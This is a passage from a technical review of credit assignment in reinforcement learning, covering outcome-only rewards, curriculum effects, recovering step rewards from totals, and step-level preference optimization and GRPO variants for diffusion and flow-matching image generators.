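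If the model starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump somewhere along the way. After a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end, so a correct first move hardly changes the chance of success. If it starts one link from the end, a correct first move finishes the task. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that when a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end, the model learns to move forward nearly every time, in a training time that grows with n², and can then follow the long chains too. When every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until training time is exponential in n. The proofs cover a one-layer network trained on exact average gradients.

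Their experiment with a real language model supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. They then tested the model on new problems at level 15, the hardest level. It solved 52.9 per cent after training on level 15 alone and 96.2 per cent after training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15. A mixture of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6 per cent, even though it included no problems as hard as those in the test. Training only on very easy problems did not carry over to harder ones.

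The trained model also seems to have learned a sensible procedure, although no one had rewarded its steps individually. Ran-Milo and colleagues had a language model examine 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task where the relevant variables formed a single chain. In 98 of them, the trained model traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward, one variable at a time.

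Easy problems also help because the model sometimes solves them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a long problem as a chain of independent sub-problems, so the success rate for the whole chain is the product of the success rates for each sub-problem. With five sub-problems at 30 per cent each, the model succeeds 0.24 per cent of the time, and only about 2 per cent of groups of 8 rollouts contain a success to learn from. If practice on shorter problems raises each rate to 60 per cent, the model solves the whole chain 7.8 per cent of the time and nearly half the groups contain a success. The paper also warns that training on the overall result can degrade particular skills. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) calls plain outcome training at the full length "hopeless" for a model that is competent only at much shorter lengths.

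Trainers may not need to order the problems by difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a similar multi-step task and finds that training on a mixture moved from easier to harder problems without a schedule. Large gaps in difficulty produced long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Judging each step separately would avoid some of these problems, so it matters how much information a trainer loses by collecting only a total. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss can be modest. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome score is the sum of these rewards. The learner has a fixed collection of N trajectories with their totals, and K candidate reward functions that include the true one. It uses least squares to choose the candidate whose sums best fit the totals, then uses that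 candidate to assign a reward to every step.

Now take any new policy π and use the chosen rewards to predict its average total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction is off by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(K/δ) / N ),

where H is the number of steps. The coverage coefficient C measures how well the data represent π. For each action in each situation, one divides how often π takes it by how often the policy that collected the data did, and C is the largest of these ratios. For a given C, halving the error takes four times as many trajectories, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. Learning from step rewards requires the same kind of coverage, so having only totals multiplies the data by at most a power of H.

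Earlier analyses often required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is a much stronger requirement. Suppose a robot passes through 20 rooms in a fixed order, taking the left or right door in each, and the data were collected by choosing doors at random. A policy that always goes left takes each left door twice as often as in the data, so C is 2. But it follows its complete route 2^20 times as often, which is over a million.

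A smaller case shows how known totals can be enough to determine the total for an untried sequence. Suppose the first step is A or B, the second is C or D, and each total is the sum of the two steps' rewards. If the totals are 5 for A then C, 3 for A then D, and 4 for B then C, the total for B then D must be 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, even though no one has tried it. The individual rewards remain unknown because adding 1 to both A and B and subtracting 1 from both C and D leaves every total the same. This is why the theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total rather than the error in each step's reward.

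Errors that cancel in the data could stop cancelling under a new policy. The proof limits this by using the fact that what follows a situation depends only on that situation and the next actions, not on the route to it. If the errors before a frequently visited point differed between routes, the same continuations could not cancel all of them, and some totals would fit badly. So when the fit is good, the errors before each such point must be nearly the same across routes, as with the +1 on both A and B.

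This argument helps much less with language models. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that their coverage condition here essentially reverts to coverage of whole trajectories. The assumption that the verdict is a sum of step rewards can always be satisfied for text, because the situation at the last token contains the whole solution and that token can be given the entire reward. But such rewards carry no information about the earlier lines.

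### When the verdict is only yes or no

A total also gives more information than most human verdicts. Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the bound is multiplied by V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. The exponential part is about 7 when V is 1 and about 22,000 when V is 5. When one result is so much better that it nearly always wins, the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

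In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect by cutting each trajectory into m equal segments and giving a verdict on each. They measured *regret*, the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy. If the verdict on a segment is the sum of its rewards plus noise, cutting the trajectory more finely hardly reduces the regret. But if the verdict is a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up rises along an S-shaped curve with the sum, the bound on regret contains the factor exp(H × r / (2m)), where H is the number of steps in the trajectory and r is the largest reward for one step. If a trajectory's rewards can total at most 10, the factor is about 148 for a single verdict and 2.7 for five. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a nearly identical exponential factor in the worst case.

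The factor comes from the flat ends of the curve, where almost all verdicts are yes or almost all are no, and a slightly better action makes no visible difference. Shorter segments have smaller sums, which lie on the steep part of the curve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, prove the same contrast for problems with very many situations. They also let the learner choose where to cut each trajectory, and equal segments still gave the best guarantee in their analysis.

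### A two-step problem that totals cannot teach

Even exact sums can hide what the learner needs. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem with only two steps that is easy with step rewards and takes exponentially many attempts with totals. The learner has to find a hidden direction v in a space of d dimensions. It picks a direction a from a long list, and the similarity x between a and v is 1 if they are the same and at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards are

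first step: (1 + x + max(x − 2/3, 0)) / 3

second step: (1 − x) / 3

The first reward rises as the learner gets closer to v, and the second falls by almost the same amount. A learner who receives them separately can tell from each attempt whether it is getting warmer or colder. In the total, x cancels:

total: (2 + max(x − 2/3, 0)) / 3.

This is 2/3 for every wrong direction, however close, and 7/9 for the right one. The learner can only try the directions on the list one by one, and the list grows exponentially with d. With separate rewards, the learner can get within ε of the best possible score after a number of attempts proportional to d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

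This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which assumes data that already cover the policies of interest. To cover every policy here, the data must include every direction reasonably often, so C would be at least as large as the number of directions and their bound would be exponential too. Anyone with such data has already done the search. A learner with step rewards doesn't need this coverage, because it can find v from a modest number of directions.

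Exploration is sometimes easier. Chen and colleagues also prove that a learner that collects its own data can succeed with totals alone if a single mixture of data would cover all the policies it might consider. The number of attempts then grows with the mixture's coverage coefficient, with H³ and with 1/ε². This is only about H times as many as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

But their method has to keep considering several explanations of the totals while it explores. Chen and colleagues show how a learner can fail if it first settles on the best-fitting step rewards and then plans with them. In their example, the first step is worth 0.20 whatever the learner does, and the second is worth 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. Under a rival explanation, the first step is worth 0, and the second is worth 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2. Both explanations predict a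 total of 0.39 for action 2. A learner that adopts the rival explanation prefers action 2, receives the predicted 0.39, and keeps choosing action 2 however long it trains. Trying action 1 once would expose the error, because the total would be 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38.

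## Does a preference between two finished images hold at every denoising step?

A preference between two finished images does not always hold at every denoising step. An image can win a comparison even though some of its steps were worse than the loser's, and researchers have found pairs whose order reverses partway through. Methods that copy the preference to every step have still improved image generators, because this training needs a weaker condition than the one their inventors assumed.

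### How D3PO turns one choice into twenty

Yang and colleagues state the assumption most plainly in their 2023 paper on D3PO (Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization). They treat image generation as a series of decisions, where each action is to choose the next, slightly cleaner image.

D3PO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. The goal is a policy that earns high scores but stays close to a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Write π for the policy's probability of an output and π_ref for the reference model's. For a given prompt, the best policy is

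π = π_ref × exp(score / β) / Z,

where β sets how strongly training discourages drift, and the normalising term Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

score = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z.

Two outputs for the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. A trainer can therefore use m = β log(π / π_ref) in place of the score and adjust the policy itself until it predicts people's choices. The loss to minimise is

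−log σ(m of the winner − m of the loser), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Yang and colleagues applied the loss to one step at a time, with m calculated from the probability of that step alone, because treating the image generator's whole trajectory as the output would have taken too much memory. A trajectory contains 20 to 50 intermediate images, and training on each takes about 6 gigabytes even when only a small set of added weights changes. The total is more than 100 gigabytes, and they had four graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

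D3PO's theory covers the first step, which both trajectories take from the same starting noise. To use the other nineteen, the D3PO paper assumes that in a preferred trajectory "any state-action pair of the segment is better than the other segment". It cites game-playing programs that give every move +1 after a win and −1 after a loss. But those programs can treat the result as a score that all the moves share, whereas D3PO copies the preference label for the whole trajectory to each step.

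The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, with 20 denoising steps. When file size or an automatic aesthetic rating replaced the human judge, D3PO did nearly as well as methods that train on the numerical scores, although it was given only the order of each pair. With human judges, it produced normal hands more often, and fewer deformed anime characters and unsafe images. Yang and colleagues also asked five raters which images best matched each of 300 prompts. The raters chose D3PO's images 55.7 per cent of the time. A method that weights training images by a reward model's score got 18.7 per cent, the untuned model 14.7 per cent, and a model trained to imitate only the preferred images 11 per cent.

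None of these tests isolates the assumption. Yang and colleagues did not train a version that updates only the first step, or one that treats some steps differently. The method as a whole clearly worked, but these results don't show how much the nineteen copied labels contributed.

### The term that does not cancel

D3PO needs the assumption because of Z, the normalising term, which is different for each situation in a series of decisions. Yang and colleagues leave it out and give the best policy as π_ref × exp(Q / β), where Q is the value just after the step. Suppose there are two actions, which the reference model picks equally often, with Q values of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The formula then gives the first action an impossible probability of 0.5 × e = 1.36. Dividing by Z = 1.36 + 0.5 = 1.86 gives the two actions probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. The proof in the paper's appendix treats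 the unnormalised expression as a set of probabilities.

The omission causes no error at the first step, because both trajectories start from the same noise and share the same Z. The formula is still approximate there, because people compare two actual images while the formula compares the average outcomes of two first steps. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error, but the bound is useful only if later steps add little randomness. If Q varies over a range of 1 and the final score has a variance of 1, their bound at 90 per cent confidence is about 3.3, even though two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

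From the second step on, the two noisy images differ, and so do their normalising terms. The quantity β log Z is a kind of average of Q that gives extra weight to the better outcomes, so it plays the part of the value before the step. Subtracting it from Q leaves a form of the step's advantage, and this is what m measures. It leaves out how good the image already was. A two-step example shows the difference:

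| | Value at the start | Value after step 1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Rejected image | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The preferred image scores 7 and the rejected image 6, but the second step lowered the preferred image's score by one point and raised the rejected image's by two. D3PO still trains the model to give the preferred image's second step a higher m than the rejected image's. The correct formula would add the preferred image's lead before that step, 8 − 4 = 4, which gives the right margin of −1 − 2 + 4 = 1.

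The problem disappears over a whole trajectory. The changes in value add up to 3 − 1 = 2 for the preferred image and −1 + 2 = 1 for the rejected one. Each sum equals the final score minus the starting value. Both images share the starting value, so it cancels, and the difference is again 1. A loss on whole trajectories therefore needs no assumption about single steps. It also gives uniform credit, because its gradient multiplies every step by the same factor, positive for the preferred image and negative for the rejected one.

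The memory requirement doesn't have to rule it out either. The factor depends only on the total margin between the two trajectories, so a program can calculate that total first, without storing anything for the gradient, and then process the steps one at a time. This takes extra computation but only one step's worth of memory.

The same algebra helps explain why D3PO works. While the policy equals the reference model, every m is zero and the factor is one half at every step. Apart from a constant, the update is then an ordinary policy gradient with a score of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so on average it reinforces steps with a positive advantage. In the experiments with human judges, Yang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which kept training near this case. As the policy moves away from the reference, D3PO's factors differ between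 steps, and the update no longer exactly matches that policy gradient.

### Diffusion-DPO's upper bound

Diffusion-DPO, also introduced in 2023 by Bram Wallace and colleagues, reaches a similar loss without assuming that the preference holds at every step. The probability of a finished image is a sum over all the trajectories that could have produced it, and *PopAlign* (2024) points out that this sum cannot be computed. Diffusion-DPO therefore assigns the reward to the whole trajectory. Its normalising term depends only on the prompt, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this term cancels between winner and loser.

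This gives a loss of −log σ(total margin), where the total margin is the sum over all T steps of the winner's m minus the loser's. To train on single steps, Diffusion-DPO replaces this loss with an upper bound, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey. The total is T times the average step margin. The curve of −log σ bends upwards, so its height at an average is never more than the average of its heights, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

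−log σ(total margin) ≤ average over steps of −log σ(T × step margin).

A trainer can reduce the right-hand side by picking a step at random and training on its margin multiplied by T. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the trajectory loss, so if it is small, the trajectory loss must be small too.

The bound can be far from the loss it replaces. In the two-step example, the step margins are 3 − (−1) = 4 and −1 − 2 = −3, so the trajectory loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. The bound is the average of −log σ(8), which is almost zero, and −log σ(−6), which is about 6, so it equals 3.0. If both margins were 0.5, their total would still be 1, and the loss and the bound would both equal 0.31. So the bound is exact only when all steps have the same margin, and it heavily penalises any step that favours the rejected image. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets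 the loss as widening the gap between the two images at each step. The loss thus encourages the preferred image to be ahead throughout, which D3PO assumes at the outset.

Diffusion-DPO makes a second approximation because it learns from existing finished images without their trajectories. It adds noise to each image and treats the result as a point the model might have passed through. The loss falls when the policy's error in removing that noise, relative to the reference model's error, drops more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. According to Liu and colleagues, the main difference from D3PO is the source of the noisy images, which D3PO takes from the model's own trajectories. Diffusion-DPO is convenient because training requires no new images. But the policy-gradient argument for D3PO does not apply to it, since that argument requires trajectories from the current policy.

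A loss that depends only on the difference between two errors can also fall while the model gets worse at producing the preferred image. This happens, for example, when the error on the preferred image rises by 0.1 and the error on the rejected image rises by 0.5. *PrefPI* (2026), which uses Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, describes this failure. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) found that penalising rejected images too hard made preferred ones worse, and it limits each update so that, to a first approximation, the error on the preferred image cannot rise.

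### How often does the order reverse?

*SEE-DPO* (2024) says that D3PO's premise "may be a strong assumption". Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, looked for direct counterexamples. They judge a noisy image by its value, because a good intermediate image can still lead to a bad final one by chance. They estimate this value by having the model predict the clean image and then scoring the prediction. They show pairs in which the eventual loser scored higher at an intermediate step, under both an aesthetic rating and ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. They say this "can sometimes" happen but don't report how often.

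Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object for a different reason in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. Early steps mostly determine an image's layout and later ones its details, but a person gives one verdict on both. Of their two example images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", the preferred one arranges the animals correctly but fuses the cat's leg with the dog's body. Copying the verdict to every step therefore rewards the late steps that drew the worse details. Liang and colleagues say they could not measure how often such conflicts occur because aesthetic labels would be hard to collect.

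*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method called Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) and examines Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of human choices between images. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the image they beat, and about 40 per cent matched the prompt less well according to an automatic measure. Over 70 per cent scored lower on at least one of the two measures. An image that won on its fine details may lose that advantage under heavy noise, which hides details before it hides the layout.

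This is weaker evidence of reversals than it appears. All the scores describe finished images, so they show how a reversal could arise but not that one did. If the two automatic scores were unrelated to people's choices and to each other, 75 per cent of winners would have the lower score on at least one by chance. The figure may therefore reflect poor scorers as well as real trade-offs between detail and layout. None of the three papers establishes how many of the copied labels are wrong.

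### Does the gradient drift towards the rejected image?

Ren and colleagues make a second objection, which would apply even if every label were right. A denoising step consists of the network's prediction plus random noise. When the network responds to parameter changes in nearly the same way at the two noisy inputs, D3PO pushes its prediction in the direction

(next winning image − next losing image) + (prediction for the loser − prediction for the winner).

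The second bracket points towards the rejected image, and they conclude that it weakens the training.

But the first bracket contains the same difference with the opposite sign. For example, if the network predicts 6 for one pixel of the winner and noise adds 1, the result is 7. If it predicts 3 for the same pixel of the loser and noise subtracts 1, the result is 2. The brackets are then 5 and −3, which add up to 2, the difference between the two noises. The push would also be 2 if both candidates had started from the same noisy image and received these noises. So for images just sampled from the current policy, the second bracket only removes a difference that existed before the step, and does not pull the model towards the rejected image.

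A shared input changes what the label means because neither candidate starts ahead. When the inputs differ, the winner may have been ahead already, in which case the label is weak evidence of which noise was better.

Ren and colleagues' ablation fits this reading. When they ranked the intermediate images but generated each candidate from a different input, the trained model reached an aesthetic score of 6.40, no better than D3PO's 6.46 in their main comparison. The ablation used a single random seed, however, while the main comparison averaged three runs. Giving the candidates a shared input raised the score to 6.69. Replacing the copied label with a separate ranking at each step therefore seems to have helped little until the two candidates also shared an input.

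### Branching from one noisy image

Three methods use this remedy: LPO, Ren and colleagues' TailorPO, and Liang and colleagues' Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO). From a noisy image, the program generates two or more candidates for the next image. A step scorer ranks them, and the DPO loss raises the probability of the best and lowers that of the worst. The program then continues from one of the candidates and branches again. Because the best and worst candidates come from the same noisy image, their normalising terms cancel exactly, as they did at D3PO's first step.

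The table shows the LPO paper's results for Stable Diffusion v1.5. PickScore predicts people's overall preference, while the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. Both are calculated on images generated from 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. GenEval uses its own prompts and tests whether the image contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The last column gives training time in hours on one A100 graphics card, including the training of any step scorer.

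| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 20.56 | 5.47 | 42.6 | – |
| D3PO | 20.76 | 5.53 | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 5.60 | 43.8 | 240 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 5.93 | 40.5 | 80 |
| LPO | 21.69 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 23 |

SPO differs from Diffusion-DPO both in its step labels and in generating new images during training. D3PO is a fairer comparison because, in Liang and colleagues' tests, SPO and D3PO both generated their own images from 4,000 prompts and relied on PickScore or a scorer derived from it. D3PO raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.53, and SPO raised it to 5.89.

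The drawback of SPO is that candidates branching from the same image have nearly the same layout, so the model learns mostly about details from comparing them. In the table, SPO's GenEval score is below that of the untrained model. On the larger SDXL, Liang and colleagues found that SPO raised the score from 53.4 to 55.2, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 59.6. When ten people compared SDXL images from the two methods, SPO won 58 per cent of the comparisons for visual appeal but only 53 per cent for general preference.

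TailorPO's results are also mixed. Ren and colleagues used 45 prompts about animals to train a separate model on each of several automatic scorers, and compared each model with a D3PO model trained on the same scorer. TailorPO averaged higher on aesthetics (6.66 against 6.46) and ImageReward (1.20 against 0.95), but slightly lower on PickScore (20.34 against 20.40). A variant that also uses the scorer's gradient to improve the preferred candidate averaged 6.96, 1.26 and 20.68 respectively. On 500 more complex prompts that the models had not trained on, TailorPO and D3PO tied on ImageReward at 0.11, but TailorPO still scored higher on aesthetics.

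Ren and colleagues also report an aesthetic score of 6.05 for TailorPO after training on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 5.89 for SPO and 5.51 for Diffusion-DPO. The comparison is biased towards TailorPO because it was the only one of the three trained on the aesthetic scorer. Training on any automatic scorer can also lead a model to exploit it. For example, models trained to produce images with small file sizes generated blank backgrounds.

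The methods differ in which candidate they continue from after branching. TailorPO always continues from the better one. Liang and colleagues tried this with SPO and it ruined the model, giving a PickScore of 17.87, compared with 21.43 when they continued from a random candidate. They suggest that always continuing from the better candidate makes the training images too uniform. TailorPO may have avoided the problem because it chose between two candidates rather than SPO's four and trained on only 5 of the 20 steps, but nobody has tested this.

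### The step scorer's copied labels

Branching requires comparing noisy images, which people cannot judge. TailorPO instead predicts the finished image and gives the prediction to an ordinary scorer. With 12 of 20 steps remaining, the estimated aesthetic score differed on average by about 5 per cent from the true average of 100 completed images, and the estimated file size by about 23 per cent. Ren and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter because training uses only the order of the candidates. But two candidates from the same image may differ by less than the error, and the paper does not measure how often the order was right. It also does not check the estimate at the two noisiest of the five steps that TailorPO trains on.

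SPO trains a step scorer on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. To train it, Liang and colleagues add the same amount of noise to both finished images and keep the original label, "assuming that their preference order can be kept". LPO also trains its scorer on noised images with the original labels. Both methods therefore still copy the label from finished images to noisy ones, but they do so when training the scorer instead of the image generator.

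The copied label does less damage there. The same heavily noised image could come from many different finished images, some of which won their comparisons and some of which lost. A scorer trained to predict the label does best by giving the proportion that won. When the noise hides whatever decided the choice, that proportion is close to 50 per cent, and the scorer learns to rate the two images about equally. With enough data, training on these labels therefore produces something like an estimate of value, even if some labels are not true of the noisy images. The weakness is that the scorer learns from pairs that often differ in layout, but then has to rank candidates that differ only in small details.

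LPO filters its training pairs to make the copied labels more reliable. It keeps a pair only if the winner scores at least as well as the loser on two measures of fit to the prompt and at most half a point lower on aesthetics. Of 511,840 pairs with a winner, 168,539 pass. Filtering raised the trained model's GenEval score from 45.7 to 48.4 and its PickScore from 21.49 to 21.69. The unfiltered version also scored higher than SPO on both, so the filter accounts for only part of LPO's lead.

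Much of the rest seems to come from judging very noisy images better. SPO's scorer works from a predicted clean image, which is badly blurred in the early steps. LPO builds its scorer from a diffusion model, which has already learned to interpret noisy images. Including the noisiest quarter of the process reduced SPO's PickScore from 21.43 to 19.77, below the untrained model's 20.53. For LPO, training on roughly that range alone gave 21.54, almost as good as training on the whole process. The early steps were worth training, but SPO's scorer could not rank their candidates reliably. Candidates can still develop different layouts in these steps, which may be why LPO improved the match to the prompt and SPO did not.

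### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to current generators

D3PO, SPO, TailorPO and LPO date from 2023 to 2025 and were tested on models that are now old. SPO and LPO are hard to apply to flow-matching models, the newer family that includes Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. The standard samplers for these models follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image, with no random choices at which to branch. Liang and colleagues state that SPO cannot be used on such models, and the LPO paper leaves flow matching to future work.

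Diffusion-DPO does not have to branch, and its simplicity has helped keep it in use. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models. *Linear-DPO* (2026) starts from the same whole-trajectory objective and derives a loss that covers both diffusion and flow-matching models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the video generators MovieGen, HunyuanVideo and Wan among the large models trained further with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

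*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) defines preferences between individual denoising steps instead of finished images. *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (2024) keeps the preference between finished images but estimates what each noisy image will look like once denoised, and the resulting loss gives the most weight to the middle denoising steps.

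## Which denoising steps earn an image's score?

The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an image fails to match its prompt, its final score doesn't show whether an early or a late step went wrong. In policy-gradient training, unlike in training with copied preference labels, the errors in credit only have to average out. How quickly they do so depends on how much the steps differ, which researchers have measured.

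### DDPO and its fifty equal scores

Most of this work builds on DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. DDPO uses the probability of each denoising step, which is easy to compute because the next picture is drawn from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. It generates a picture in 50 steps and scores the finished picture. It then subtracts the running average score for that prompt, divides by the spread, and gives all 50 steps the resulting score.

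One of the scores came from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored pictures. The same predictor measured the improvement, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the new wolves.

Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression. That method adds noise to finished pictures and trains the network to remove it, as in a generator's original training, but gives more weight to pictures with high scores. DDPO did better on all three tasks in the comparison. Both methods apply a picture's score equally to early and late denoising, though, so the result is not evidence about uniform credit.

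### Making a deterministic sampler random

DDPO needs denoising steps to be random so that each has a probability, but flow-matching models follow fixed paths. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding randomness at each step without changing the overall distribution of images.

In these models, a noisy picture is (1 − t) × clean picture + t × noise, where t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. The network predicts v, the difference between the noise and the clean picture, and the deterministic sampler subtracts d × v at each step, where d is the step size. The random version is

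next picture = current picture − d × (v + (σ² / 2t) × n) + σ√d × ε.

Here n is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture, ε is fresh random noise, and σ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. The extra term removes some of the old noise, lowering its variance from t² by about σ²d, which is the variance of the added noise. For small steps, the sampler therefore produces the same distribution of noisy pictures as before at every noise level, but each step is now a random draw from a bell curve.

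GRPO then works as it does for text, and every denoising step of an image gets that image's advantage within its group. Newer methods such as *AdaGRPO* (2026) start from the same rule.

Liu and colleagues set the amount of noise to σ = a√(t / (1 − t)) and found that learning was slow at a = 0.1 and fastest at about 0.7. Much larger values ruined the pictures, so none earned a reward. Training on pictures made in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 was more than four times as fast and reached the same reward, even though the training pictures looked worse.

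Flow-GRPO, which credits every denoising step equally, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63 to 95 per cent and its accuracy at writing requested text in a picture from 59 to 92 per cent. Automatic checks produced both sets of figures.

### How much does each step affect the score?

In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual steps affect an image's score. They made one step random and kept the others deterministic, so any difference between pictures from the same starting noise came from that step. They calculated the spread of PickScore results for 200 prompts with 24 pictures each. The spread was largest when they randomised one of the first three steps (0 to 2) and close to zero for steps 6 to 8. This fits the usual order of generation, in which the layout comes first and the details later.

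Under uniform credit, a late step is therefore like choice C in the earlier two-choice example. Its random choice hardly affects the score, so its credit depends almost entirely on what happened at other steps.

But the measurement also reflects the sampler's settings. Under the formula for σ, the sampler adds nine times as much noise at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1 if the steps are the same size. When the noise is small, the spread of the scores equals the amount of noise times the score's sensitivity to a change of a given size. He et al. found that the spread closely followed the noise level. If the spread were exactly proportional to the noise, the score would be equally sensitive at every step, and the whole difference in spread between steps would come from the sampler.

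Training changes the network's predictions, not the random noise, so a late step whose noise has little effect may still have a prediction worth improving.

### Equal scores, unequal noise

He and colleagues argue that treating all steps equally lets the late ones dominate training. The gradient multiplies each step's score by a factor proportional to √(d(1 − t) / t). This factor is nine times larger at t = 0.1, late in denoising, than at t = 0.9, because a small shift in the centre of a narrow bell curve changes the probabilities a lot.

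This argument is incomplete for Flow-GRPO, where the average push on a step depends on both the factor and how strongly the step's noise affects the score. If the score is equally sensitive to changes at both points, the late noise affects it a ninth as much, which exactly cancels the larger factor. The derivation in *TempFlow-GRPO* doesn't show this cancellation because it divides each step's scores by the spread that step alone produces, whereas Flow-GRPO divides all steps' scores by one common spread.

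The factor multiplies the luck from other steps in full, so the push at t = 0.1 is about nine times as noisy as the push at t = 0.9, even though the two have the same average. Uniform credit is right on average here too, but the late steps contribute most of the noise.

One remedy is to multiply each step's loss by its noise level, which makes the pushes about equally noisy. This reduces noise but adds some bias, because the late steps get less weight than the exact gradient would give them. The method requires no extra pictures, and every step can keep the same score. In the GenEval tests of He and colleagues, this weighting raised the result after 1,200 updates from 0.82 to 0.92, a larger gain than the 5 points or so they credit to branching, their method for scoring steps separately.

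### Branching at one step

Branching turns the measurement into a training method. For each step, the program follows the deterministic path to that point, makes several random versions of the next picture and finishes each one deterministically. The differences between the final scores determine the credit for that step alone. He and colleagues used four starting noises per prompt and six branches from each, for a group of 24, the same size as in Flow-GRPO. Their full method compares only pictures that share a starting noise, so that pictures get no credit for a lucky start.

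*Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts many of these training methods into one framework, describes the procedure as estimating a step's value by looking ahead several times and applying a heuristic weighting over time. The reward model scores only finished images, so no step scorer has to score noisy ones.

Because the method finishes every branch, generating the pictures with 10 steps takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO, although the update itself takes the same time. Even so, at higher resolutions the full method reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in a third to a half of the training time. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, it needed 80 updates to match 300 of Flow-GRPO's, but that comparison overstates the gain because each of the 80 took longer once picture generation is included.

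The method's lead also depends on the baseline. On PickScore, it finished about 1.7 per cent above the original Flow-GRPO but only 1.0 per cent above a version that normalised scores separately for each prompt. So a good part of the first lead was unrelated to the denoising steps. All the scores in these comparisons came from reward models and GenEval's object detector, the same scorers used in training.

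### Averaging over a tree

*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) uses less computation by letting pictures share most of their early steps. It starts from one noise sample and chooses a window of three consecutive steps. Every branch splits into three at each step in the window, which gives 27 finished pictures. Steps outside the window are deterministic. A step's credit is a weighted average of the scores of all the pictures that descend from it.

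In a smaller tree, the first step is A or B, and each then splits in two. Suppose A leads to pictures that score 1.5 and 0.3 above the group average, while B leads to one that scores 0.1 above it and one that scores 1.9 below. Averaging each pair with equal weights gives A +0.9 and B −0.9. Uniform credit would have rewarded B in the picture that scored 0.1 above average.

The second step under A that led to 0.3 still gets +0.3, although its sibling did much better. So averaging removes the effect of luck after a step, but the step still gets credit for any advantage it inherited from earlier steps. Ding and Ye's weights are also questionable. They weight each branch by its probability, but the sampler already produces probable branches more often, so a plain average would estimate the value without counting the probability twice.

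They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPS-v2.1, a reward model built from human preferences, and compared the result with three methods that credit every step equally: Flow-GRPO, the closely related DanceGRPO, and MixGRPO, which adds randomness only within a moving window. All the models generated images in 10 steps and trained for 250 epochs.

| Method | Seconds per update | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
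|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.273 | 0.89 | 5.95 | 0.400 |
| DDPO | 166 | 0.276 | 1.01 | 5.95 | 0.390 |
| DanceGRPO | 174 | 0.356 | 1.37 | 6.31 | 0.377 |
| MixGRPO | 145 | 0.365 | 1.23 | 6.43 | 0.361 |
| TreeGRPO | 72 | 0.374 | 1.33 | 6.51 | 0.370 |

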